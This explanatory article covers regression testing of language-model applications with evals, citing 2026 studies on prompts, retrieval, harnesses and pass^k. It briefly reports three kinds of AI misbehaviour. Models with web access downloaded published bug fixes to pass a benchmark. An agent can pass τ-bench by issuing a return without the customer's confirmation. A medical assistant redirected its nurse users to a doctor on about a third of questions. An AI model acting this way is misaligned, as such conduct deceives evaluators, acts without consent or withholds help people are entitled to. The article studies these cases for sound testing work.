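# Regression testing of language-model applications with evals

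## What are an eval and a regression test?

Regression testing means rerunning a program's existing tests after a change to find anything that used to work and no longer does. Software engineers have done this for decades. An eval (short for evaluation) is a newer kind of test that gives an AI system an input and grades the result. Teams that build products on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use evals for regression testing. They run the same evals on the version in use (the baseline) and the changed version (the candidate), and look for behaviour that got worse.

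### Regression testing in ordinary software

Definitions of regression testing differ mainly in what they count as a change. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reading 3* defines it as "running all your tests after every change". The 2013 international standard, quoted in imbus' *regression testing* glossary entry, also covers changes to the environment in which the program operates. NASA's *Incomplete software regression testing*, a page of the agency's software handbook, adds updates to third-party components. Those updates matter a good deal for language-model products, because the model is usually a third-party component. Yoo and Harman (2010) point out in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* that a change inside such a component can disturb the rest of the system, and that the people who depend on the component cannot see its internals.

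In a narrower sense, a "regression test" is a test that reruns an input that once exposed a bug. Engineers keep the test permanently after fixing the bug, because somebody may well make the same mistake again. Google's *Testing for Reliability* compares the resulting collection to "a gallery of rogue bugs".

Regression testing normally relies on knowing the right answer in advance and on code that gives the same output every time. Bender's *Testing Overview* gives a test for a calculator program that subtracts 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. Suppose an engineer rewrites the subtraction code to make it faster, and the new code returns 3. The test compares 3 with −3 and fails. Nobody has to judge whether 3 is a reasonable answer, because there is only one right answer and the engineer has already written it down. The old code returned −3 every time, so the failure can't be due to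 chance and the new code must be at fault.

Engineers can run a regression test without knowing the right answer. In a method described in lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, they assume that the current version is correct, log its output, and compare the output of every later version with the log. If a change was not meant to alter behaviour, any difference is suspicious.

Regression testing depends on repeatability, and engineers go to some trouble to protect it. A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code is "flaky", and Bender reports that a few flaky tests among a couple of hundred are enough to be a serious drain on a team. Google therefore bars its smallest tests from using the network or the disk, two common sources of random failure.

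### The parts of an application

Consider an online shop with a customer-support assistant on its website. The assistant is an application, meaning the whole system that a customer meets, and it has several components that the developers can change separately:

- The model is a language model that an outside company runs on its own servers. It takes in text and produces text.
- The system prompt is a page or so of standing instructions that the developers wrote. It sets the tone and the rules, for instance that any refund above $100 needs a human.
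- Retrieval is a search over the shop's policy pages.
- The refund tool is a small, ordinary program that can write to the shop's refund database.
- The harness is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the tools, manages the context (the text the model has in front of it) and decides when to stop. Some people call it a scaffold.

There are also settings, such as how much randomness to allow when the model picks its words.

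A signed-in customer writes, "The kettle in order 4417 came cracked. Please refund it." The harness passes the message to retrieval, which finds the policy passage on damaged goods. The policy allows a full refund to the original card within 30 days of delivery. The harness then combines the system prompt, the passage, the order record and the customer's message, and sends the result to the model. The model returns a structured request to run the refund tool on order 4417 for $38. The harness runs the tool, which adds a row to the refund database and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the context and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a message that apologizes to the customer and says $38 is on its way to the card. Because the output contains no tool request, the harness shows it to the customer and stops.

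The customer sees only the last message, but several parts of the application contributed to the result. Retrieval gave the model the 30-day limit, which it could otherwise only have guessed. The refund tool let the application issue the refund instead of only writing about it. The system prompt supplied the $100 ceiling, and the harness connected the model's text to a program that moves money.

### The same request as an eval

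The vocabulary of evals is fairly settled, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets most of it out. (An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps with tools, as the support assistant does.) The basic unit is the case, one test with a fixed input and criteria for success; Anthropic's own word for it is "task". A case for the kettle request could look like this:

- Starting state: a test copy of the shop's database, in which order 4417 is a $38 kettle that arrived 12 days ago, with no refund so far.
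- Input: the customer's message, word for word.
- Criterion for the database: at the end there is exactly one new refund, for order 4417 and for $38.
- Criterion for the reply: it gives the amount and the destination of the money, and it promises nothing that the policy page does not offer.

A trial is one attempt at the case. Each trial needs a fresh copy of the database, since a refund left over from the previous attempt would change the next test. A grader scores the trial. A few lines of code can check the database, but the reply needs a more flexible grader, usually another language model with a written list of criteria, or else a person, who is slower and more expensive. A suite is a set of cases that a team runs together; Anthropic's example is a support suite that covers refunds, cancellations and escalations.

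The case has separate criteria for the reply and the database because the two can disagree. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message announces a booking, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. In the kettle case, the reply may announce a refund although the tool call failed and the database has no new row. A grader that reads only the reply would miss this failure. The refund may also be correct while the reply gives the wrong amount, so that the customer writes in again to complain. Catching that error requires checking the reply as well as the database.

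*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a public set of customer-service cases built on this distinction. In one case, a second language model plays a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one is possible, the customer will settle for whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain two specific sums, 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course. Checking the final state restores an exact expected answer, at least for the database, but preparing the cases takes effort. Yao and colleagues reworded the customer's instructions until only one end state was possible, and ran each retail case more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. They acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing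 the return without first asking the customer to confirm, because the database ends up correct.

### Two assumptions that fail

The calculator test relied on two assumptions, that there is one correct output and that the same input gives the same output on every run. Zhou (2026) observes in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* that machine-learning systems violate both.

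A language-model application often has no single correct output. There are thousands of good ways to tell a customer about a $38 refund, and an exact comparison with a stored reply would reject nearly all of them. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued" in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. What is acceptable can also depend on who is asking. Exact comparison can fail even for numerical answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader marked 96.12 as wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and several other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

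Repeatability fails because the same prompt can produce different answers, even when the model isn't set to choose words at random. Most applications allow some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model still gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

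The answers differed because of other people's traffic. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Occasionally the difference is enough to change which token is chosen. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out identical, though in a separate speed test the improved version took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26. A company that rents its model can't apply this fix, because it doesn't run the server. Even with the fix, exact comparison would be unreliable, because a harmless edit to the system prompt can change the wording of good replies.

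Repeated runs of the same case can differ in result as well as wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each case, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. Some cases were airline-service requests from τ-bench, including refunds. For each case they computed the share of successful runs, *p*, and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always passes or always fails scores 1, one that passes half the time scores 0, and one that passes four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, which is also a language model, but real customers vary their wording too.

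Teams therefore replace exact outputs with graded criteria like those in the kettle case, so any reply that meets the criteria passes. They also replace the single run with a pass rate, the share of trials that succeed. If the baseline passes the kettle case in 19 of 20 trials and the candidate in 12 of 20, something has probably broken, even though the baseline failed once and the candidate mostly works. Teams still use a version of the Carnegie Mellon shortcut, logging the current version and comparing the next one with it, but they compare grades instead of text. A regression eval tests whether the application still does what it used to, while a capability eval measures how much it can do. Anthropic recommends that a regression eval pass nearly 100% of the time, so that a drop is easy to notice.

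A pass rate can make an application that deals with the public look more reliable than it is. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that *k* trials of the same case all succeed. If each trial has a 75% chance of success, three in a row succeed only about 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). The estimate from *n* trials with *c* successes is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the trials. Eight successes in ten trials give 56/120 for *k* = 3, or about 47%. A shop that handles refunds has reason to look at pass^k as well as the average, because each customer expects their own refund to work.

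### From software to agents

Yoo and Harman credit Leung and White with the first systematic approach to regression testing, which sorted old test cases into those worth rerunning, those a change could not affect and those a new specification had made obsolete. This approach suited machine-learning models poorly, because developers expected a model to make some mistakes and mostly judged a new version by its overall accuracy. By 2020 researchers had begun testing models in more detail: *CheckList* tested language models on particular behaviours, and other researchers monitored commercial image-recognition services for unannounced changes. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) applied regression testing to prompts and language models accessed through APIs, using toxic-comment detection as a trial case. They argued that a test should fail when the score for a group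 of related inputs drops past a threshold, not whenever a single answer changes. *CASPER* (2026) presents an automated way to work with such groups. For agents, *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant decline in quality. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) returns to building tests from past bugs, with software that records an agent's failed run, then replays chosen parts of the recording while new code runs live in the rest. In its benchmark, the resulting tests failed on faulty code and passed on repaired code for all six recorded failures, though the model calls were simulated.

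## Why can a change to any one component alter the whole application?

The developers of the support assistant can replace its model, prompt, search index or harness separately, but the application's behaviour depends on how these components work together. The developers have no specification of how changing one component will affect what the others contribute, so they have to measure the effect on the assembled application.

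### Why testing the parts is not enough

In ordinary software, interfaces limit how far a change can reach. An engineer can rewrite the inside of the refund tool, and the code that calls it will work as before as long as the tool still turns the same order numbers and amounts into the same database rows. Boundaries like this allowed Leung and White to identify the tests that a change could affect.

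A language model's interface fixes little more than the form of the exchange. Ma and colleagues point out that an update can change a model's responses without changing its API signature (the formal description of its inputs and outputs). The harness combines the other components' contributions into one long text for the model, and each word of the reply can depend on any part of that text. A change to one component can therefore affect how the model uses what the others contribute. Suppose the developers improve retrieval, and it now also finds a passage allowing staff to refund up to $150 as a goodwill gesture. The model may start approving refunds of $120, even though the system prompt still requires a human for refunds above $100. A test of retrieval alone would have recorded an improvement.

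In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google described the same difficulty in older machine-learning systems as the principle that "changing anything changes everything". A trained model mixes its input signals, so changing one can change how much the others count. The paper extends the principle to settings, data selection and nearly every other adjustment. Plenty of changes have no effect that a user would notice, so the principle is too strong as a literal prediction. It is better read as a warning that nobody can tell from a change itself how far its effects will spread.

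Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the average score *y* of model *m* in harness *h* as

*y* = μ + α*ₘ* + β*ₕ* + γ*ₘₕ* + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α*ₘ* is the model's average effect across all harnesses, β*ₕ* is the harness's average effect across all models, γ*ₘₕ* is the effect specific to that pair, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. If γ were always zero, a team could measure each component once and add up the results. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical cases, three times each. The choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness and the interaction γ for 12% each, and repeated runs for 18%.

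Prompts and models also interact. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) built a question-answering assistant that runs on an Android phone for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. With a plain prompt, the chosen model told users to see a doctor on about a third of questions, even though the users were the clinicians. Ren wrote a fuller prompt that asked for concrete first-line treatment and a structured consultation, and tested both prompts with three models on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Another language model graded the answers.

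| Model | Share of key facts in the answer, plain → fuller prompt | Answers flagged as dangerous, plain → fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n (small) | 0.297 → 0.389 | 4 → 15 |
| Gemma 4 (small) | 0.139 → 0.338 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (large) | 0.295 → 0.553 | 1 → 0 |

With the fuller prompt, all three models became more informative, but Gemma 3n also gave more answers that could hurt a patient, such as a syphilis dose about a tenth of the correct one. The rise is smaller than the table suggests, because a second model upheld all four flags under the plain prompt but only about seven of the fifteen under the fuller one. No clinician has reviewed these judgements. Still, a team that had tested the fuller prompt only on the large model would have expected it to make the assistant safer, and would have shipped a more dangerous assistant if it used Gemma 3n.

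### When the model changes under a fixed prompt

Ma and colleagues' toxic-comment study shows what early updates to commercial models did to prompts that had been working. They took five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each of the ten pairs of an older and a newer model as a possible update. They wrote four prompts:

- a bare instruction to label the text "toxic" or "non-toxic", followed by the text
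- the same instruction placed after the text
- a detailed description of toxicity, then the instruction
- the bare instruction with two worked examples

They ran each prompt with each model at temperature zero on 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform and 174 GitHub discussions.

In 80 before-and-after comparisons covering ten model updates, four prompts and two datasets, accuracy fell 58.8% of the time, and most of those drops were larger than five percentage points. The same update could have opposite effects on the same task in different datasets. Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 lowered accuracy on the GitHub discussions by 16.8 points on average and raised it on Civil Comments by 11.8. In 55% of updates, accuracy rose for some prompts and fell for others. On Civil Comments, the detailed prompt was the best choice for four models in a row, but on the fifth, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct,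 it scored 73.3% while the prompt with two examples scored 82.0%.

These percentages come from obsolete models and a task that asks for a single label. The Civil Comments sample was also lopsided. Of its 1,000 comments, 959 were harmless, so a program that called everything harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination in the study. Accuracy on that sample therefore mostly measured false alarms. But Ma and colleagues saw similar results with F1, a score that gives no credit for correctly passing harmless comments.

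Across all updates in the study, 10.9% of predictions on individual comments went from right to wrong. Ma and colleagues asked for each label 20 times with some randomness switched on, and found that 63.8% of these regressions were on comments where the answer never varied. A developer who checked for unstable answers in advance would therefore have missed most of the regressions. In the GitHub set, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the data. A moderation tool would have missed more abuse, and a developer tracking only its overall accuracy would have had little sign of where the errors were.

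Developers often had no say in when these updates happened. "gpt-3.5-turbo" was an alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer model at any time, and by November 2023 OpenAI had moved it twice. An application that requested gpt-3.5-turbo got different behaviour from one day to the next with no change to its own code. Between the March and June 2023 versions, the bare instruction lost 9.6 points on Civil Comments, while the prompt with examples gained about 4. Developers could avoid sudden changes by requesting a dated snapshot, but snapshots expire. OpenAI had already scheduled four of the five models for retirement in 2024, so developers could only postpone the move.

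Providers still differ in whether a model's name refers to a fixed version. Starace (2026) found three conventions when fixing the versions of five commercial models for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, the name without a date is an alias, and the developer must add the date to get a fixed snapshot. From version 4.6 on, Anthropic's undated names refer to fixed snapshots. Google's preview models have no identifier more specific than the preview name, so a developer can't fix their versions. A team that wants to control when its models update has to look up the rule for each one.

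Provider-side settings can change even when the model's version is fixed. Many teams reach models through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which routes requests to various hosts. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, warn that the default sampling settings and the choice of host can shift between runs. The effect of a setting can also depend on the rest of the application. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, turned off one model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before it answers. The pass rate fell by 11 points in one coding harness and rose slightly in two others.

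### When better search gives no better answers

Retrieval has several parts that a developer might change. Most systems cut the documents into passages called chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the index stores these lists. The same model converts each question, and the search returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. Numbers from different embedding models cannot be compared, so a new model normally requires a new index. The standard procedure, according to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), is to convert every document again, build a second index beside the first, validate it and switch the traffic over, although what validation should involve is less obvious than it sounds.

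Ren replaced the embedding model in the Zanzibar assistant and kept the answering model and the documents the same. On the Kenyan cases, retrieval precision (the share of returned passages that are relevant) rose from 0.270 to 0.396. The share of key facts in the answers went from 0.125 to 0.126, a smaller difference than between two runs of the same configuration. With retrieval switched off, the share was 0.178. To check whether the model's frequent advice to see a doctor was hiding a benefit from the new embedding model, Ren repeated the comparison with a prompt that had nearly eliminated that advice. All the scores rose, but their order stayed the same. The share was 0.268 with the old embedding model, 0.279 with the new one and 0.328 with no retrieval.

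A second experiment showed more clearly that a component can do better on its own benchmark without improving the application. Ren added a reranker, a model that reorders the search results, and trained it on more than 150,000 graded pairs of questions and passages. Precision on a retrieval benchmark built from the same guidelines rose from 0.485 to between 0.72 and 0.79. On the Kenyan questions, neither precision nor the answers improved, so Ren shipped no reranker.

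Passages with high retrieval scores can still lead to poor answers. A relevance score measures whether a passage is on the right topic, but a good answer requires a particular fact and a model that will use it. Ren attributes most of the problem to the small answering model, which often gave vague answers regardless of which passages it received.

Irrelevant passages also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the shop's old search returned the damaged-goods policy and a page about delivery times, which the model could easily ignore. A better search engine replaces the delivery page with the policy on unwanted goods, which has a 14-day limit and a restocking fee. Because that policy is closer to the question, the model may apply the wrong limit to the cracked kettle. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) finds that the irrelevant passages returned by stronger retrievers are more distracting than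 those returned by weaker ones, and that the more distracting a passage is, the more it lowers accuracy, even when the correct passage is also present. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) similarly reports that the passages near the top of the results are more distracting in more advanced retrieval pipelines.

Conventional retrieval scores don't measure this harm. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) tests a score that subtracts points for distracting passages. That score's correlation with final-answer accuracy is about 10 points higher than that of nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality. When no relevant passage was available, excluding the most distracting passages halved the number of wrong answers because the model declined to answer more often.

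Better retrieval can still improve answers. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) changes only how a system splits its documents and keeps GPT-4.1 as the answering model throughout. The search found complete information for 68% of questions, up from about 58%, and the correctness of the answers rose from 70% to 78%. The system answered 65 of 99 questions instead of 49, because it less often responded that the context lacked the answer. Missing information had been the main limit on this system, whereas in Zanzibar a relevant passage existed for 96.5% of the questions and the weak point was the small model's use of it.

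The same retrieval change can help one model and hurt another. *RAG-NIMBF* (2026), a benchmarking framework, reports results for MMR, a search setting that avoids returning near-duplicate passages. MMR raised faithfulness (how well the answer sticks to the retrieved text) by 5 or 6 points on two models and lowered it by 1 to 4 points on three others. The smallest differences may be noise, but a team whose model gained 6 points and a team whose model lost 4 would make opposite decisions about the setting.

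### How much does the harness matter?

Most evidence on harnesses comes from coding agents, and the 2026 findings were mixed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Their best-known example is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a public set of software-engineering problems. The model solved 45.9% of the problems in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The scores of six leading models, all run in SEAL, spanned only 4.9 points. However, these numbers come from a public leaderboard, not from an experiment designed to isolate the effect of the harness.

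Starace tested three harnesses and five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and reading files. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst harness on the harder questions reached 28 points when trials spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and 14 when they were counted as failures. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two. That is a flaw in an experiment meant to compare ways of organizing an agent, but a developer who replaces a harness along with its tools makes both changes at once.

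Other controlled comparisons found much smaller differences. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line cases. The pass rates of any two harnesses with the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and with so few cases most of those gaps could have been chance. Token use differed far more. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harness Goose passed 48% of cases and used about 28,000 tokens per solved case, while OpenCode passed 50% and used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so the gap came from the amount of text in each turn. The cost need not be 40 times higher, because providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, and the harnesses count tokens in different ways. Two versions of an application with equal pass rates can also leave users with quite different problems. In this comparison,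 Goose tended to stop without a solution, OpenHands more often submitted plausible but wrong work, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

Liu and Han tested whether swapping the harness changes more results than rerunning the same harness, which most earlier comparisons had not checked. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, on cases from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. On the 45 hardest cases, a plain rerun flipped 13% of results at the median, meaning that a case passed in one run and failed in the other. A harness swap also flipped 13%, and a change of model flipped 26%. They also ran one model on a larger set of 445 cases. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other, but in the second, two of them differed by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. The second run alone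 would have suggested a harness effect, but over both runs together the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Chance therefore explains some of the disagreement, since many published gaps come from single runs, but unequal conditions explain more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own early trials with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

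But real harness effects remained after these precautions, and they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest cases, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Averaged over the models, the differences between harnesses were close to zero because the gains and losses cancelled. OpenCode probably trailed with Qwen because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, as Claude Code did. 34 OpenCode trials ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the losses, though not enough to rule out chance. The missing feature would have little effect with a model that writes short replies.

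*MedicalHarness* shows the same thing by switching single mechanisms on and off. Many harnesses summarize old parts of a conversation when the context fills up. At the models' normal context sizes, this happened in only 2–5% of trials, so it could explain little of the gap between harnesses. When Wang and colleagues imposed a smaller context limit and then switched summarizing off, one model's success rate on browser tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. A test suite of short conversations can therefore fail to show how much long conversations depend on such a mechanism.

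How much of the work the harness does also matters, because the more it does, the more a change to it can break. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examine a data-collection benchmark whose harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and graded the submitted data against the truth, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 to 0 on a scale of 0 to 1. They also tested the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, whose customer-service cases resemble the shop's, and found that changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on the same scale.

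The 2026 results are therefore compatible. Swapping one competent harness for another often changes the pass rate little on average, but it can change it a great deal for a particular pairing of model and harness. A developer has one particular pairing, so the average is of limited help. However, the assembled application is easier to measure reliably than the model inside it. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the rankings on existing leaderboards would hold up on new cases or in other harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimates were 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems of model and harness, and 0.15 to 0.84 for models considered apart from any harness.

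### What ordinary harness releases do

Developers update a harness far more often than they replace it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 10 to 18 releases a week for four popular coding harnesses. Most such tools update themselves or press the user to update, so a developer can get a new version without choosing to. Users who notice a decline usually blame the model rather than the harness.

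The researchers installed 35 successive versions of one harness, Qwen Code, and ran each twice on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified cases with the same model. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend over time, and one of the earliest versions did best. Chance explains part of that range, since two runs of the same version disagreed on about 12% of cases, and at that rate the scores of 35 identical versions would typically span about 10 percentage points. Chance is much less likely to explain the rise in token use, from about 391,000 per case in the first nine versions to about 668,000 in the latest.

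The effect of a change can go unnoticed. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and fixed the same share of bugs, 26%, but it used 52% more tokens and made 10.6 tool calls per case instead of 7.3. The researchers traced the increase to two of the six sets of changes in the release. Small additions add up because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. During the study, the opening instructions and tool descriptions grew by about 8% and the number of turns by 18%, and each extra turn included the longer opening text and all the history before it.

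Every regression that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented had passed the project's automated checks. Those checks tested the harness as ordinary software, and the regressions appeared only when the new code ran with the model on real work. Changes to the code that manages context or communicates with the model were most often associated with declines, while changes to security features and extensions seldom were. This is a correlation in one project, but it gives teams some idea of which changes to check most carefully.

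### Trivial edits and better models

Some changes, such as an added comma, look too small to justify rerunning the whole suite, and some evidence supports this view. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, then removed the shell instead, then tried a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 finished within one case of its usual score on the 45 hardest cases. Ren stored the Zanzibar model's weights at three levels of numerical precision and found almost no difference in the answers. A strong model can evidently tolerate considerable change. The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Liu and Han calculated that 45 cases would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time.

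The size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Two of the prompts Ma and colleagues tested differed only in whether the instruction came before or after the text. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, moving the instruction to the end lowered accuracy on Civil Comments from 68.8% to 51.8% and raised it on the GitHub discussions from 63.8% to 79.3%. With gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the same move changed accuracy by less than three points on either dataset. Newer models may well be less sensitive to word order, but a developer who relies on that without running a short test is guessing.

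Some edits don't require rerunning the evals. If an engineer renames a variable in the harness, ordinary tests can confirm that the harness still sends the model exactly the same text with the same settings and handles the reply in the same way. Any difference in the eval results would then be due to chance. An edit to the text sent to the model, however small, does require rerunning the evals.

A model upgrade also needs checking, even if the new model is described as strictly better, because a benchmark score can't establish that it is at least as good on every case that matters to this application, in this harness and with this prompt. In Ma and colleagues' study, 87.9% of the updates that raised overall accuracy also made at least one previously correct answer wrong. A set could contain up to 1,000 comments, so chance alone could sometimes cause one such error. One update raised accuracy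 with the detailed prompt by 7.7 points on Civil Comments but still made 1.8% of the previously correct answers wrong.

Liu and Han's tables include a newer example. DeepSeek introduced V4.1-Flash to replace V4-Flash. With the new model, the number of hard cases solved rose from 19 to 27 in OpenCode, but in mini-SWE-agent it fell from 22 to 21 in one run and to 20 in another. The older model had only one run in each harness, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but a team using mini-SWE-agent would have seen no sign of the improvement that was obvious in OpenCode.

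Upgrading one component can also change how much the others help or hurt. In the Zanzibar project, adding retrieved passages lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by 0.01, but lowered a 33-billion-parameter model's score by 0.10. Without retrieval, the larger model scored about 0.26 and the smaller one less than 0.10. A team that switched to the larger model and kept retrieval would have lost much of the improvement, and would have found out only by testing the new model with and without retrieval.

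## How does a regression eval differ from a capability benchmark?

A new model usually comes with scores on benchmarks, which are public capability evals, so a team considering the model may wonder why it should run its own regression evals. The two kinds of eval sometimes share cases but differ in most other ways.

| | Regression eval | Capability benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the application still do what it used to? | How much can this model or agent do? |
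| Object tested | The whole application, in two versions | Usually a model, in a harness that the tester picks |
| Quantity estimated | The difference between the versions, case by case | The level of one version, as an average score |
| Cases | Core workflows and past failures | Tasks that current models often fail |
| Expected pass rate | Nearly 100% | Low at first, with room to rise |
| Held fixed | Everything except the change under test | The cases and the scoring rules |
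| Decision | Whether to release a change | Which model to try, or what to build next |

Companies also write private capability evals for their own agents. Like regression evals, these test the whole application, but their purpose is still to measure how capable the agent is.

### A level or a difference

Let *pᵢ*(A) be the baseline's chance of passing case *i*, and *pᵢ*(B) the candidate's. A capability eval of the candidate estimates the average of *pᵢ*(B) over all cases. A regression eval estimates the differences *dᵢ* = *pᵢ*(B) − *pᵢ*(A), and the team looks for cases where *dᵢ* is negative. The difference between the two average scores is only the average of the *dᵢ*, which can be positive even when several cases get much worse. A method that estimates average scores well may therefore be poor at finding regressions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates an evolving agent's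 full benchmark score from a subset of the cases, and acknowledges that the accuracy of these estimates does not directly measure regression detection.

The object tested also determines what counts as error. If a model does unusually well in one harness, anyone ranking models in general has to treat that advantage as noise, because it may disappear in another harness. A team that ships the model in that harness should treat it as a real strength. In Hardy and colleagues' formulas for ranking complete systems, the effects of the model, the harness and the particular pairing all count as signal. When they rank models, only the model's effect counts as signal, and the variance due to pairings (Wang and colleagues' γ), divided by the number of harnesses tested, counts as noise. Adding cases does not reduce that noise. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar cases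 would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097 on a scale of 0 to 1. Benchmark builders therefore need to test more harnesses, while the team only has to test the one it ships.

Public benchmark scores seldom come from identical conditions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compiles 2,604 of them and warns that they may differ in reasoning effort, temperature, prompt, grader, harness and even benchmark version. In a regression eval, the team keeps all of these the same for both versions of the application, so any real difference in scores comes from the change.

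Even then, a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in capability. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts how Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, saw a new model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis eval. The transcripts showed that the new model tended to cap the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared. The lost points would have been a real improvement for an application that shipped with the same defect, but they were not evidence of a more capable model.

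### How a case moves from one suite to the other

In January 2026, Anthropic recommended that teams building agents keep two kinds of eval suite. A capability suite should start with cases the agent mostly fails, so that engineers have something to improve. A regression suite should run alongside it to check whether work on those cases has broken something else. After launch, a capability case that the agent passes nearly every time can move to the regression suite.

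Suppose the shop wants its assistant to handle a harder request, such as returning two of three items when the customer paid partly with a gift card. At first the assistant succeeds in 3 trials out of 20. The engineers rewrite the refund tool and the prompt, and after some months it succeeds in all 20. They then move the case to the regression suite. Its input, starting database and criteria stay the same, but the engineers now interpret its results differently. Passing 15 trials out of 20 would have been excellent progress at the start, but now it would be a reason to stop a release.

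A team that moves cases from a capability benchmark to a regression eval too soon will get false alarms. A case with a true pass rate of 80% has about a one-in-three chance of passing five trials in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so five passes are weak evidence that the application handles it reliably.

Many regression cases were never part of a capability suite. Arize lists customer incidents, reported failures and repaired bugs as the usual sources, which matches the older, narrower meaning of "regression test". For regulated software, Zhou proposes a small, frozen suite that combines core workflows with past failures and draws on existing tests of facts, policy, privacy and bias. The team compares the candidate with the baseline to see whether the candidate has broken a constraint, for instance by leaking sensitive data or answering a request that the baseline refused.

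The capability suite helps a team decide what to build. Anthropic's engineers often build features that only work "well enough" today, betting that models will improve within a few months. When a new model appears, they run the suite to see which features now work as well as they hoped.

Anthropic reports that Descript, a video-editing company, regularly runs separate suites for capability benchmarking and regression testing. Keeping them apart stops gains on hard cases from hiding losses on old ones.

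### When nearly everything passes

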